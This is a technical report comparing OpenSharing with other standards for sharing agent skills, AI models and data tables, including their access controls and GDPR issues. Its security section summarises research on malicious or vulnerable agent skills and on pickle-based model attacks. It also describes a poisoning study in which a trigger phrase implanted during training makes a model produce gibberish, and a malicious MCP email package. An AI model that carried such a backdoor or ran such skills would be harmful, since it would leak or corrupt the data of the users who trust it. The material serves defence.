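Before the bank's agent can value a holding, the company and the bank have to agree on terms. The agent then has to find the skill, show that it has permission to read it, get the files and understand them. After that, it needs the prices. Existing standards cover different parts of this sequence.

The Agent Skills format lets different agents understand the same skill by defining how to lay out its folder. Any company's agent can read "bond-prices" if it supports the format. According to Deutscher (2026) in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, teams can use someone else's skill without restructuring the files first.

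Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms have adopted the standard, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and people have published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. OpenSharing is meant for private skills that a supplier gives to its customers, and those totals don't separate them from public ones.

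On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) now has ten projects, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent. The Linux Foundation hosts OpenSharing separately from these projects.

The format had no version number at the time of the donation, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) pointed out, so two products could both support "Agent Skills" but follow different versions of it. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidance. The format also doesn't cover how a skill gets from one organisation to another, which at least two other projects were working on before OpenSharing launched.

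### Publishing skills on a website

In the simpler of the two, an organisation lists its skills in a file at a fixed address on its website, much as many sites have a file at a fixed address for search engines. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes this as a draft convention led by Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. The file is at:

```
/.well-known/agent-skills/index.json
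```

A developer at the bank could give an installation tool the company's web address and the name "bond-prices". The tool would read the list, find the skill and install it, as Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* explains. The bank would then have a saved copy and be responsible for updating it.

Publishers have already had to adapt to changes in the draft. Version 0.2, from March 2026, moved the file to a new address and required each entry to include the full address of its skill, according to *Migrate skills discovery from v0.1 to v0.2*, a request on one project's GitHub page. With the old version, agents had sometimes guessed the file name wrong.

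This method works well for a skill that anyone may read. If the company wanted to limit "bond-prices" to paying customers, it would have to add a login to its website and give the bank's software a way to log in.

### Serving skills through MCP

The second project adds skills to MCP, which many agents already use to connect to other software. A company that offers a service to agents runs an MCP server, which lists the "tools" (actions) an agent can call and the "resources" (documents) it can read. In *Skills Over MCP*, Jones (2026) compares a tool without instructions to a product without a manual. The project aims to let the server supply the instructions as well.

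It does so by treating each file in a skill as a resource with its own address. For the company's skill, the addresses would be:

```
skill://bond-prices/SKILL.md
skill://bond-prices/scripts/accrued_interest.py
skill://bond-prices/references/column_guide.md
skill://bond-prices/assets/report_template.md
```

When the bank's agent software connects, it checks whether the server supports skills and gets a list of their names and descriptions. As on Databricks, the agent then loads files only when a task needs them. The company can use the MCP login to decide who sees which skills. When it changes an instruction, clients that read skills live get the new text.

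The Model Context Protocol's working group on skills completed this extension on 13 September 2026, by which time some suppliers already supported it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that agents built with its .NET software could load skills from an MCP server, and OpenAI added support to its plugins on 26 August.

Arcade's *Skills Over MCP explained*, written between OpenAI's release and the final text, describes the draft at that point. The server sent a fingerprint and a size for each file so that the client could detect altered files. A skill was limited to 512 files and 16 MB. The "bond-prices" skill would easily fit, but the company's 16 GB language model would be a thousand times too big.

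### Where MCP and OpenSharing combine or compete

A bank on Databricks can use both OpenSharing and MCP. OpenSharing brings the skill from the company to the bank's catalog, and the bank's agents read it there through Databricks' MCP server. The skill is in the Agent Skills format.

The company could also run its own MCP server and let the bank's agents connect to it directly, so neither side would need OpenSharing for the skill. This suits the bank on Snowflake, which Databricks doesn't allow to receive skills. The bank could read the price table through OpenSharing's Iceberg interface and the skill through MCP, provided that its agent software supports the extension. That would be better than packing the skill into a table, since the agents could find the skill by its description. But the company would have to run two systems, and to end the bank's access it would have to withdraw it in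 both.

MCP could in principle supply the prices too, through a tool on the company's server that takes a range of dates and returns the matching rows. For the week of 2 to 8 March, that is 35,000 rows. If the tool put them all in the agent's context at ten words or numbers a row, it would add 350,000 words or numbers. OpenSharing gives the same rows to a query engine, which can work out the answer and pass only that to the agent.

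The company could build a tool that does the calculation on its side and returns a single number. The bank would then have to tell the company which bonds it holds, and each new kind of question might need a new tool. MCP is therefore a reasonable way to look up the price of one bond, while OpenSharing is better for analysing the whole market.

### Asking another company's agent

Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents built by different companies work together. The company would publish an "agent card", a file listing what its agent can do and where to reach it. The bank's agent would send a question such as "What is this holding worth?" The company's agent would answer using its own copy of the skill and the table.

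Agent cards also list "skills", but these are descriptions of tasks that the agent performs for others, not folders of instructions that others can read. With Agent2Agent, the bank gets the result without receiving either asset, much as it does with a Genie Agent that has all the optional controls switched on.

### Model hubs and container registries

Companies could share models with other organisations long before June 2026. The best-known way is through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and data sets. A supplier can upload a model, keep it private or approve each request for access, and update it later. Recipients can download a particular version with open-source software. But the service belongs to one company, and the supplier has to upload a second copy of its model.

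A container registry is closer to an open standard. A container packages a program with the other software it needs to run, and a registry is a server that stores containers for other machines to download. The Open Container Initiative, a Linux Foundation project founded in 2015, defines the requests that registries accept. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others run registries that follow its specification, and a company can run its own.

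Registries can also store other kinds of files, including models. The bank's software would first download a manifest, a short list of the model's parts that gives a fingerprint and size for each. It would then download only the parts it didn't already have. If the company corrected the code that turns credit ratings into numbers, the bank would download a few kilobytes and reuse its 16 GB of weights, but it would have to download the weights again if the company retrained the model.

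A registry therefore gives the bank a login, versions and a way to check a model's size before downloading it, but it doesn't by itself ensure that two companies describe a model's inputs in the same way. ModelPack, another Linux Foundation project, sets out how to package a model for a registry. OpenSharing would replace a download method that already works, but its advantage would be that the bank could get models from the same place as the tables they work on.

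### Descriptions, contracts and marketplaces

Google's Open Knowledge Format, which appeared in the same month as OpenSharing, is a format for storing background information for agents in plain text files. The company could use it to explain what each column in the price table means, which would overlap with the column guide in its skill. Step-by-step instructions and scripts would still go in the skill. McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Introducing OKF v0.3*, report that organisations already pass collections of these files to one another. Version 0.3, released on 18 November, adds a way to state a licence within a collection and rules to make different tools read the collection the same way.

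It is a format, so it doesn't replace OpenSharing. The company could put the files in a volume and share them with a bank that also uses Databricks, or send them another way.

The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* covers the agreement between the two sides, which the Delta Sharing specification leaves to contracts and email. It defines how organisations publish data, negotiate agreements and get access under rules for using the data. The company could offer its price table on the condition that the bank doesn't resell it. The bank's system could accept those terms or propose others, and the data would become available once both sides agreed. The protocol leaves the transfer to other technology, so the bank could use the protocol to negotiate and then read the table through OpenSharing.

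Snowflake combines many of these steps in one product. If the bank uses Snowflake, it can find the company's price table in Snowflake's marketplace, accept the terms, pay and start querying without installing a connector. The company can also supply an application that runs in the bank's account but hides its code, which an ordinary skill can't do. If the bank isn't a Snowflake customer, the company can create an account for it and pay for the bank's usage, but the bank has to work with the data in Snowflake or export it.

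Snowflake decides how all this works. Manik Surtani, the Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer, had such arrangements in mind when he said in a keynote that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property", as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*. A bank that already uses Snowflake may care less about Snowflake's control than about how easily it can start using the data.

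The Linux Foundation's release says that OpenSharing "eliminates reliance on proprietary marketplaces". OpenSharing can replace the part of a marketplace that delivers data, but a marketplace also helps suppliers find customers, display prices and collect payment, and the sharing specification has no requests for these. Databricks itself runs a marketplace on top of the protocol.

The table shows how each option would help the bank's agent get the skill and the prices.

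| Option | Terms of use | Finding the skill | Permission | Delivering the skill | Delivering the prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills format | Can name a licence | No | No | No, defines the folder only | No |
| Index on a website | No | Yes | Left to the website | Yes | No |
| MCP with skills | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small amounts |
| Agent2Agent | No | Finds an agent instead | Yes | No | Answers only |
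| Hugging Face | Licence and access requests | Yes | Yes | As ordinary files | As an uploaded copy |
| Container registry | No | By its name | Yes | As ordinary files | Poorly suited |
| Open Knowledge Format | Can state a licence | No | No | No, describes data | No |
| Dataspace Protocol | Yes | Yes, if listed as data | Yes | Through another protocol | Through another protocol |
| Snowflake | Yes | Within Snowflake | Yes | As files or in an application | Within Snowflake |
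| Delta Sharing specification, April 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Databricks' own OpenSharing service | Through its marketplace | Yes | Yes | To Databricks users | To any platform |

### Was OpenSharing the first?

Databricks called OpenSharing "the first open protocol to cover agent skills, AI models, and unstructured data". It also claimed, more broadly, that organisations had until then lacked any standard way to exchange skills or models with one another.

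The broader claim is wrong about models, because a company could already put a model in a container registry, give a customer a login and let the customer download it through a published standard. Suppliers may have used registries inconsistently, though, and many probably preferred a hub or a custom arrangement.

Open sharing of "unstructured data" also predates OpenSharing. *Open Cloud Mesh* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes many internet standards, describes a protocol in use since 2016. The protocol lets users of one file-sharing platform, such as Nextcloud, share files with users of another, such as ownCloud, and is widely used by universities and research institutes.

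Databricks has a better case on skills, as the dates show:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes the Agent Skills format as an open standard |
| 1 February 2026 | An MCP interest group on skills forms |
| 12 March 2026 | The draft for listing skills on a website reaches version 0.2 |
| 16 April 2026 | The MCP group becomes an official working group |
| 10 June 2026 | The Linux Foundation launches OpenSharing |
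| 13 September 2026 | MCP's skills extension becomes final |

In June 2026 there was a standard format for skills but no finished standard for delivering them. Counting drafts, OpenSharing was at least the third attempt at a delivery standard. The public material from its launch doesn't include requests for skills, and MCP was probably the first to finish a specification for delivering them, in September.

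The narrower claim, that OpenSharing was the first to cover tables, models, files and skills together, is the easiest to defend, because none of the alternatives was designed to deliver all four under one set of permissions. The Dataspace Protocol comes closest, as it can describe any kind of data, but it needs other protocols to deliver it. However, the claim is about what the project intends to cover. In December 2026, only Databricks' own service seemed to offer all four together, and only between its customers.

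Stephen Catanzano, the Omdia analyst in TechTarget's article, repeated the broader claim that organisations previously "had no standardized way to share these AI components across platforms". The article mentions MCP and Agent2Agent as part of a trend towards open standards, but it doesn't discuss MCP's work on skills, which had been under way for four months.

### Will enough organisations adopt it?

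The fourth premise matters most, because a protocol helps a pair of organisations only if both use it. If half of the 20 suppliers and half of the 30 banks adopt it, it covers 10 × 15 = 150 pairs, a quarter of the total.

| Adoption in each group | Pairs covered | Implementations | Links still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Half | 150 | 25 | 450 |
| 80% | 384 | 40 | 216 |
| All | 600 | 50 | 0 |

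The first organisations to adopt a protocol therefore get little from it, which can stop it from spreading. OpenSharing is past this stage for tables because it inherited Delta Sharing's users and connectors, but not for skills, which a supplier can still share only with customers on Databricks.

Competing standards make the problem worse. If suppliers and banks were each split evenly among three protocols, only a third of supplier-bank pairs would have a protocol in common. Standards for sharing skills could divide users in the same way. Besides OpenSharing, MCP and the website index, there is Agent Plugins, a package format announced in August 2026 that can bundle skills with MCP settings. Another draft submitted to the IETF proposes using a publisher's web domain to verify its skills.

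MCP starts from a stronger position with agents. The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 10,000 MCP servers had already been published when the foundation launched in December 2025, and Arcade reports that nearly every agent product can connect to one. But support for skills is optional, and many products don't yet support the resources that the skills extension depends on. In the working group's early experiments, models also often ignored the skills they were offered and used the tools directly.

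OpenAI's version shows how a standard can fragment even when a large company adopts it. Arcade found that OpenAI copied a skill when a developer submitted a plugin and didn't read later changes from the server. OpenAI also allowed only five skills per plugin and 5 MB per skill. If the company behind "bond-prices" corrected the skill, a bank using the plugin would keep the old instructions until the company resubmitted it. Arcade sells software for managing MCP connections, so it has an interest in the problem, but its business also depends on the standard it is criticising.

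Outside commentators were mostly optimistic about OpenSharing. *Databricks hands Delta Sharing to the Linux Foundation and levels it up*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, argued that its success depends on adoption by other companies, and called it "a good bet" that enough of them would join to avoid dependence on one supplier. McKnight thought OpenSharing "could be quite significant". The Techstrong.ai, TechTarget and heise online articles did not compare OpenSharing with the other ways to share a skill, so their optimism is more useful as a judgement about demand than about which standard will win.

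Because the main options all use the Agent Skills format, the financial data company doesn't have to guess which will win. It can write "bond-prices" once, put it in a Databricks share for some customers and offer it to the rest through an MCP server. The skill is a few small files, so a second copy costs almost nothing to store, and an automatic process can update both copies whenever the instructions change. Supporting two protocols for a petabyte of tables would be a much bigger commitment.

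## What access control protects and what it leaves to trust

The bank has to decide whether its agents should follow "bond-prices", whichever protocol delivers it. The Linux Foundation promised "secure, cross-organizational sharing" at the launch, and Databricks promised "secure" access to agent skills at their source. "Secure" can mean that only the provider's chosen recipients can read a share, or that what they read is safe to use.

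The first kind of security mainly protects the company that shares, and the second protects the bank. Tokens, permissions and logs provide the first, but they do nothing against a harmful skill that the company, or an intruder in its account, puts in the share.

### Tokens that last up to a year

With the bearer-token method, Databricks generates a token and gives the company a link that the bank can use once to download the credential file. If a thief uses the link first, the bank will find that it no longer works and can report the problem, but the thief already has the token. When a link goes to the wrong person, Databricks advises the company to withdraw access to the share, cancel the old token at once, send a new link, and restore access only after someone has used the new link.

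Databricks now limits tokens to one year, although the Delta Sharing specification allows permanent ones. Tokens issued before 25 February 2026 will stop working on 25 February 2027 if they have no expiry date or a later one. Databricks had originally set this deadline for 8 December 2026. Tokens used in scheduled jobs need to be replaced before the new deadline, or the jobs will fail.

When the company replaces a token, it can keep the old one valid for a while, such as a day, to give the bank time to install the new one. If the company suspects theft, it should make the old token expire immediately, even though the bank's queries will fail until someone installs the new one.

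The company can also choose to accept the token only from certain internet addresses, so that a thief elsewhere can't use it. This restriction doesn't automatically cover pre-signed URLs, because the storage service checks those, not the sharing server. To cover them, the company would need a similar restriction on its storage.

### Tokens from the recipient's own login system

Databricks' *Enable Open ID Connect (OIDC) federation for OpenSharing recipients* describes the alternative. OpenID Connect is a standard that lets one system rely on another to confirm who a user is. The company first asks the bank which people or programs should have access, then writes a policy. If the bank's login system is Microsoft's Entra ID, the policy could look like this:

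```
Issuer:         <address of the bank's login system>
Subject claim:  groups
Subject:        <ID of the bond analysts' group>
Audience:       <ID of the app that Databricks registered in Entra ID>
```

To open the price table in Power BI, an analyst signs in to the bank's login system with a password and, if the bank requires it, a second proof of identity, such as a phone code. The login system then issues a signed token that lists the analyst's groups. Databricks checks that the token comes from the right login system, is meant for the right application and lists the right group. The bank decides how long the token lasts.

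If the analyst moves to another department, the bank removes them from the group and their next token no longer matches the policy, so the company doesn't have to do anything. With a bearer token, a former employee who kept the credential file could keep reading prices until the token expired or the company replaced it.

A nightly job can't type in a code from a phone, so the bank registers it as an application in its login system. The job may still need a secret to get its tokens, but that secret stays inside the bank.

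| | Databricks bearer token | Token from the bank's login system |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Databricks, for the company | The bank |
| How long it lasts | Up to a year | As long as the bank chooses, usually a short time |
| Whom it identifies | The bank as a whole | A person, group or application |
| Second proof of identity | No | Yes, for people, if the bank requires it |
| What happens when an analyst leaves | The company has to replace the token | The bank closes the analyst's account |

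Anyone who steals a short-lived token can use it until it expires, which can be long enough to copy a small table. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could download all 730 MB of bond prices in about a minute. A short lifetime mostly protects future data. A thief who stole a one-hour token on 8 March would get the prices up to that day, while one who stole a token valid until 31 December could collect almost ten more months of prices.

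Some recipients can't use this method. A small customer may not have a suitable login system, and Databricks doesn't support it for recipients invited by email. It is also less portable than the table protocol. The profile file in the April 2026 Delta Sharing specification has a field for a bearer token but none for a login system, so a company with its own server may have to add support for this method itself.

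### What the logs record

A provider that uses Unity Catalog can see who created or changed a share and what each recipient did with it. Recipients on Databricks can keep their own logs. The provider may notice if someone uses a stolen token at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar address, but only if a person or an automatic alert checks the logs.

The default settings make it harder to tell which data a recipient read. According to Databricks, open recipients of newly shared tables get folder credentials if the table is eligible. Only the storage logs then show which files they open, so the company must have turned on those logs before a theft to see which files were opened.

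### Restricting rows and columns

Databricks customers often restrict tables for their own staff with row filters, which hide certain rows from certain users, and column masks, which hide or change the values in a column. A customer might use a row filter to show its junior staff only government bonds.

The company can't directly share a table that has a filter, because an outside recipient such as the bank reads the Parquet files without going through the engine that applies the filter. The filter may also depend on the company's own user groups, and nobody at the bank belongs to those.

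The company can share a dynamic view instead, whose result depends on who is asking. It first gives each recipient one or more properties, such as the type of bond it has paid for. The view then refers to them:

```sql
CREATE VIEW market.daily.customer_prices AS
SELECT date, bond_id, clean_price,
  CASE WHEN CURRENT_RECIPIENT('plan') = 'full'
       THEN full_price END AS full_price
FROM market.daily.closing_prices
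WHERE issuer_type = CURRENT_RECIPIENT('issuer_type');
```

Suppose 1,200 of the 5,000 bonds are government bonds. A bank with the properties "government" and "basic" gets 1,200 rows a day with an empty full_price column. A bank with "corporate" and "full" gets the other 3,800 rows with both prices. The company maintains one view for all its customers.

The way a query is written determines what a recipient with a missing property can see. If the company forgets to set a bank's issuer type, nothing matches and the bank gets no rows. But if the query hid full_price only from customers on the "basic" plan, a bank with no plan would see it. A provider should therefore write rules that grant access rather than rules that hide data, and test them with a recipient that has no properties.

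The properties belong to the recipient, so all the bank's analysts see the same rows unless the bank adds its own restrictions.

### How often skills are unsafe

These controls stop the wrong people from reading "bond-prices", but none checks the skill's instructions or scripts. The best evidence on unsafe skills comes from public collections, where almost anyone can publish one.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills gathered from two large marketplaces. The study's software searched for risky patterns and used a language model to interpret the instructions. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. The most common vulnerabilities let data leak out (13.3%) or let a skill gain more permissions than it should have (11.8%). The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for those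 with only instructions.

In the researchers' validation test, 86.7% of the skills the software flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. If those rates hold for the whole sample, about 1,100 of the 8,126 flagged skills were false alarms, and the software missed about 1,500 vulnerable ones. The two errors nearly cancel out, and correcting for them gives a vulnerability rate of about 27%.

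Many vulnerabilities are careless mistakes. The researchers thought 5.2% of the skills had severe problems that strongly suggested malicious intent. In a second study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two community registries, checked what the suspicious ones did, and confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for more than half of them.

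One percentage is more than 30 times the other, partly because finding a suspicious pattern is easier than proving harmful behaviour. A test of behaviour can also miss a skill that does harm only under conditions the test doesn't create. The true rate of harmful skills in these public collections probably lies between the two.

The risk also depends on the collection. In *ToxicSkills* (2026), the security company Snyk reported critical problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, so at most 1.9% of the skills were confirmed malicious. Snyk sells security tools, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

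None of these studies sampled skills that suppliers share privately with paying customers, which is what OpenSharing is for. The bank knows the financial data company and has a contract with it, so deliberate attacks should be much rarer than in a public registry. But an established supplier can still write careless scripts.

A scan also can't determine whether a skill suits a particular bank. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentspace* (2026), a scan report on a public skill that uploads files to an outside service, rates the skill "safe" but lists external downloads, command execution and data exfiltration (sending data out) among its findings. The rating makes sense because the skill is meant to upload files, and its instructions limit it to files the user chooses. A bank that forbids staff to upload documents to outside services would still have to reject it.

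Banks may also have limited time for such reviews. In the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), three in five teams shipped code faster than they could review it for security, and false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30%. The survey covered software teams in general, but skills with scripts add to the same security review workload.

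### What can be wrong with a model file

A malicious model file can give an attacker control of the program that loads it, even before anyone uses the model. This can happen with pickle, a common Python format, because it stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include running other code. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

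In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. They built a tool that works out what a particular kind of model needs to do while loading and blocks everything else. In their tests it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and rejected all the malicious ones, while existing scanners missed some known malicious models. The tool's main drawback is that it failed to load the other fifth of harmless models, which a bank would have to load some other way.

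In April 2025, the security company Protect AI reported on six months of scanning models for Hugging Face. It had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the repositories were affected. The count includes anything suspicious, so most of the issues may not be attacks.

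The bank can avoid the loading problem by accepting only Safetensors files and reviewing any code that comes with them. But the model's weights can also cause harm. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added harmful documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The experiment covered only this fairly harmless behaviour, but a scanner that looks for dangerous code would find none in such a model.

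Even the tiny yield model can go wrong this way. If someone changed its rating weight from 0.4 to 0.3, the estimate for the A-rated bond would fall from 3.8% to 3.6%. The file would load normally and contain no harmful code. The bank would notice only if it compared the model's estimates with known bond yields.

### When an approved asset changes

Suppose the bank's security team reads "bond-prices" on Monday and approves it. On Tuesday the company edits the accrued-interest script, and on Wednesday the bank's agents run a script that nobody at the bank has seen. Each step is an ordinary use of live sharing. Databricks explains that the provider can replace a published skill by editing a folder and uploading it again.

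If the company had 100 customers with live access, an attacker who broke into its account could reach all of them with one edit. Customers with their own saved copies would have a chance to stop the attack if they reviewed the update before installing it.

Something similar happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email. According to the security company Koi, its publisher released 15 harmless versions before adding a line of code that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Reviewing any of the earlier versions would not have revealed a problem.

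Live sharing also has a security advantage, because it delivers corrections just as quickly. If the company fixed a vulnerable script, agents with live access would use the safe one the next time they loaded the skill, while a bank that had saved the old version would keep the vulnerability until it updated. The bank might reasonably accept live updates to a skill that contains only text and can do nothing but read prices. Using a saved version and reviewing each change is safer for a skill that runs code or can send messages.

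### Signatures, versions and licences

A bearer token proves to the company that a request comes from the bank, but the bank has no equivalent proof that the company wrote the skill that the bank receives. An encrypted connection confirms which server sent the files and protects them in transit, but it doesn't protect against someone changing them on the server beforehand.

A digital signature would help the bank detect tampering. The company would calculate a fingerprint of the folder and sign it with a private key kept away from the sharing server. The bank would calculate the fingerprint of the folder it received and check the signature with the company's public key. If an intruder had changed a line in the script, the fingerprints would differ. A fingerprint without a signature gives less protection when it comes from the same server as the skill, because the intruder could replace both.

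The Delta Sharing specification doesn't appear to define signatures, and its support for the other safeguards is also thin:

| Safeguard | April 2026 specification | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | None apparent | Agree on a public key and check each version |
| Provenance (who made an asset, and from what) | Free-text comments and properties on a share | Ask for the author, source code and training data |
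| Version pinning | A client can request an older version of a table if the provider shares its history | Save approved skills and models with their fingerprints |
| Scanning | None apparent | Scan each version and test it in isolation |
| Licence terms | No dedicated field apparent | Put them in the contract |

The missing safeguards matter much more once a share contains scripts and models as well as tables, since a price table doesn't run code on the bank's machines. Databricks says that permissions, tags and audit logs on its platform also apply to skills. A team could tag a skill as reviewed, but the tag wouldn't prove that the files hadn't changed since.

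Other projects have begun to define some of what is missing. Stacklok's *Skills extension API* records each skill's version, licence and source repository, and lets a client list earlier versions. The example record points to a version label in the repository. A publisher can usually move that label to different files, so a bank would still want a fingerprint.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Governed Resource Identity and Discovery Architecture for OpenAgenet*, argue that users who find a skill also need to know which identity its publisher registered, which authority accepted it and whether the accepted package is current. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, not yet a standard, and it leaves businesses with the difficult task of agreeing on an authority they all trust.

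The bank and the company can use signatures without waiting for a new sharing protocol. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, which like OpenSharing belongs to the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool records a fingerprint for every file in a model's folder and signs the list. The company could share the signature in the same folder as the model, as long as the bank got the public key separately.

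A signature shows who approved a file, but a supplier can sign a badly written script as easily as a good one. The bank should therefore limit what the skill can do. The accrued-interest script needs only the price table, so the bank can run it without internet access or permission to read customer records. With these limits, a mistake or an attack could still produce a wrong number, but the script couldn't send the bank's data anywhere.

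### Does leaving data in place satisfy EU law?

Many of the tables that organisations want to share, unlike tables of bond prices, contain personal data. heise online argued that leaving data in place makes it easier to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article didn't name any provision that depends on where the data is stored.

The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data, using it and making it available to others, as well as storing it. Suppose a hospital in Munich lets an AI company in Frankfurt read a table of patients. Whether or not the company keeps a copy, the hospital needs a legal basis for giving it access, and stricter rules apply because the data concerns health. If the company works on the hospital's behalf, the two also need a contract that limits what the company may do with the data.

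More rules apply when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out three conditions for an international transfer in *Guidelines 05/2021*, adopted in final form in 2023:

1. The GDPR applies to the organisation that sends the data or gives access to it.
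2. That organisation discloses the data, or otherwise makes it available, to another organisation.
3. The other organisation is in a country outside the area.

Under the guidelines, remote access can meet these conditions even if the data only appears on a screen. So if the hospital shares its table with a separate company in India, that counts as a transfer even though the files stay in Munich. The hospital then needs one of the GDPR's grounds for transfers, such as a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses combined with an assessment of local law.

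Under the second condition, there is no transfer if one of the hospital's own doctors opens the table on a business trip to India, because the doctor isn't another organisation. The hospital must still protect the data, and it may decide that access during the trip is too risky.

Regulators have enforced these rules in a case about remote access. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, including €485 million for transfers to China. TikTok stored European users' data mainly in other countries, but staff in China could access it. The regulator found that TikTok hadn't shown that the data had protection equivalent to that in the EU. Late in the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that a limited amount of the data had been on servers in China, but the original case concerned remote access. TikTok has challenged the decision in court.

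Live sharing can still help with some duties under the GDPR. It lets the hospital offer a view with only the rows and columns that a recipient needs, which fits data minimisation. Fewer stored copies also mean fewer places where a breach can occur. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone who received it. Recipients that read the live table get the correction with their next query, but the hospital still has to tell those that might have saved the old data.

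Restricting which columns a recipient can see may matter more legally than leaving the files in place. The hospital could replace names and patient numbers with codes and keep the key to itself. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The data remains personal data for the hospital, and a recipient might still identify someone from a rare disease and a postcode.

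When the hospital deletes a patient's records from a Delta Lake table, the old data file can stay in the folder, where a recipient with folder credentials might still open it. To erase the data, the hospital also has to remove the old files, including any in replicas.
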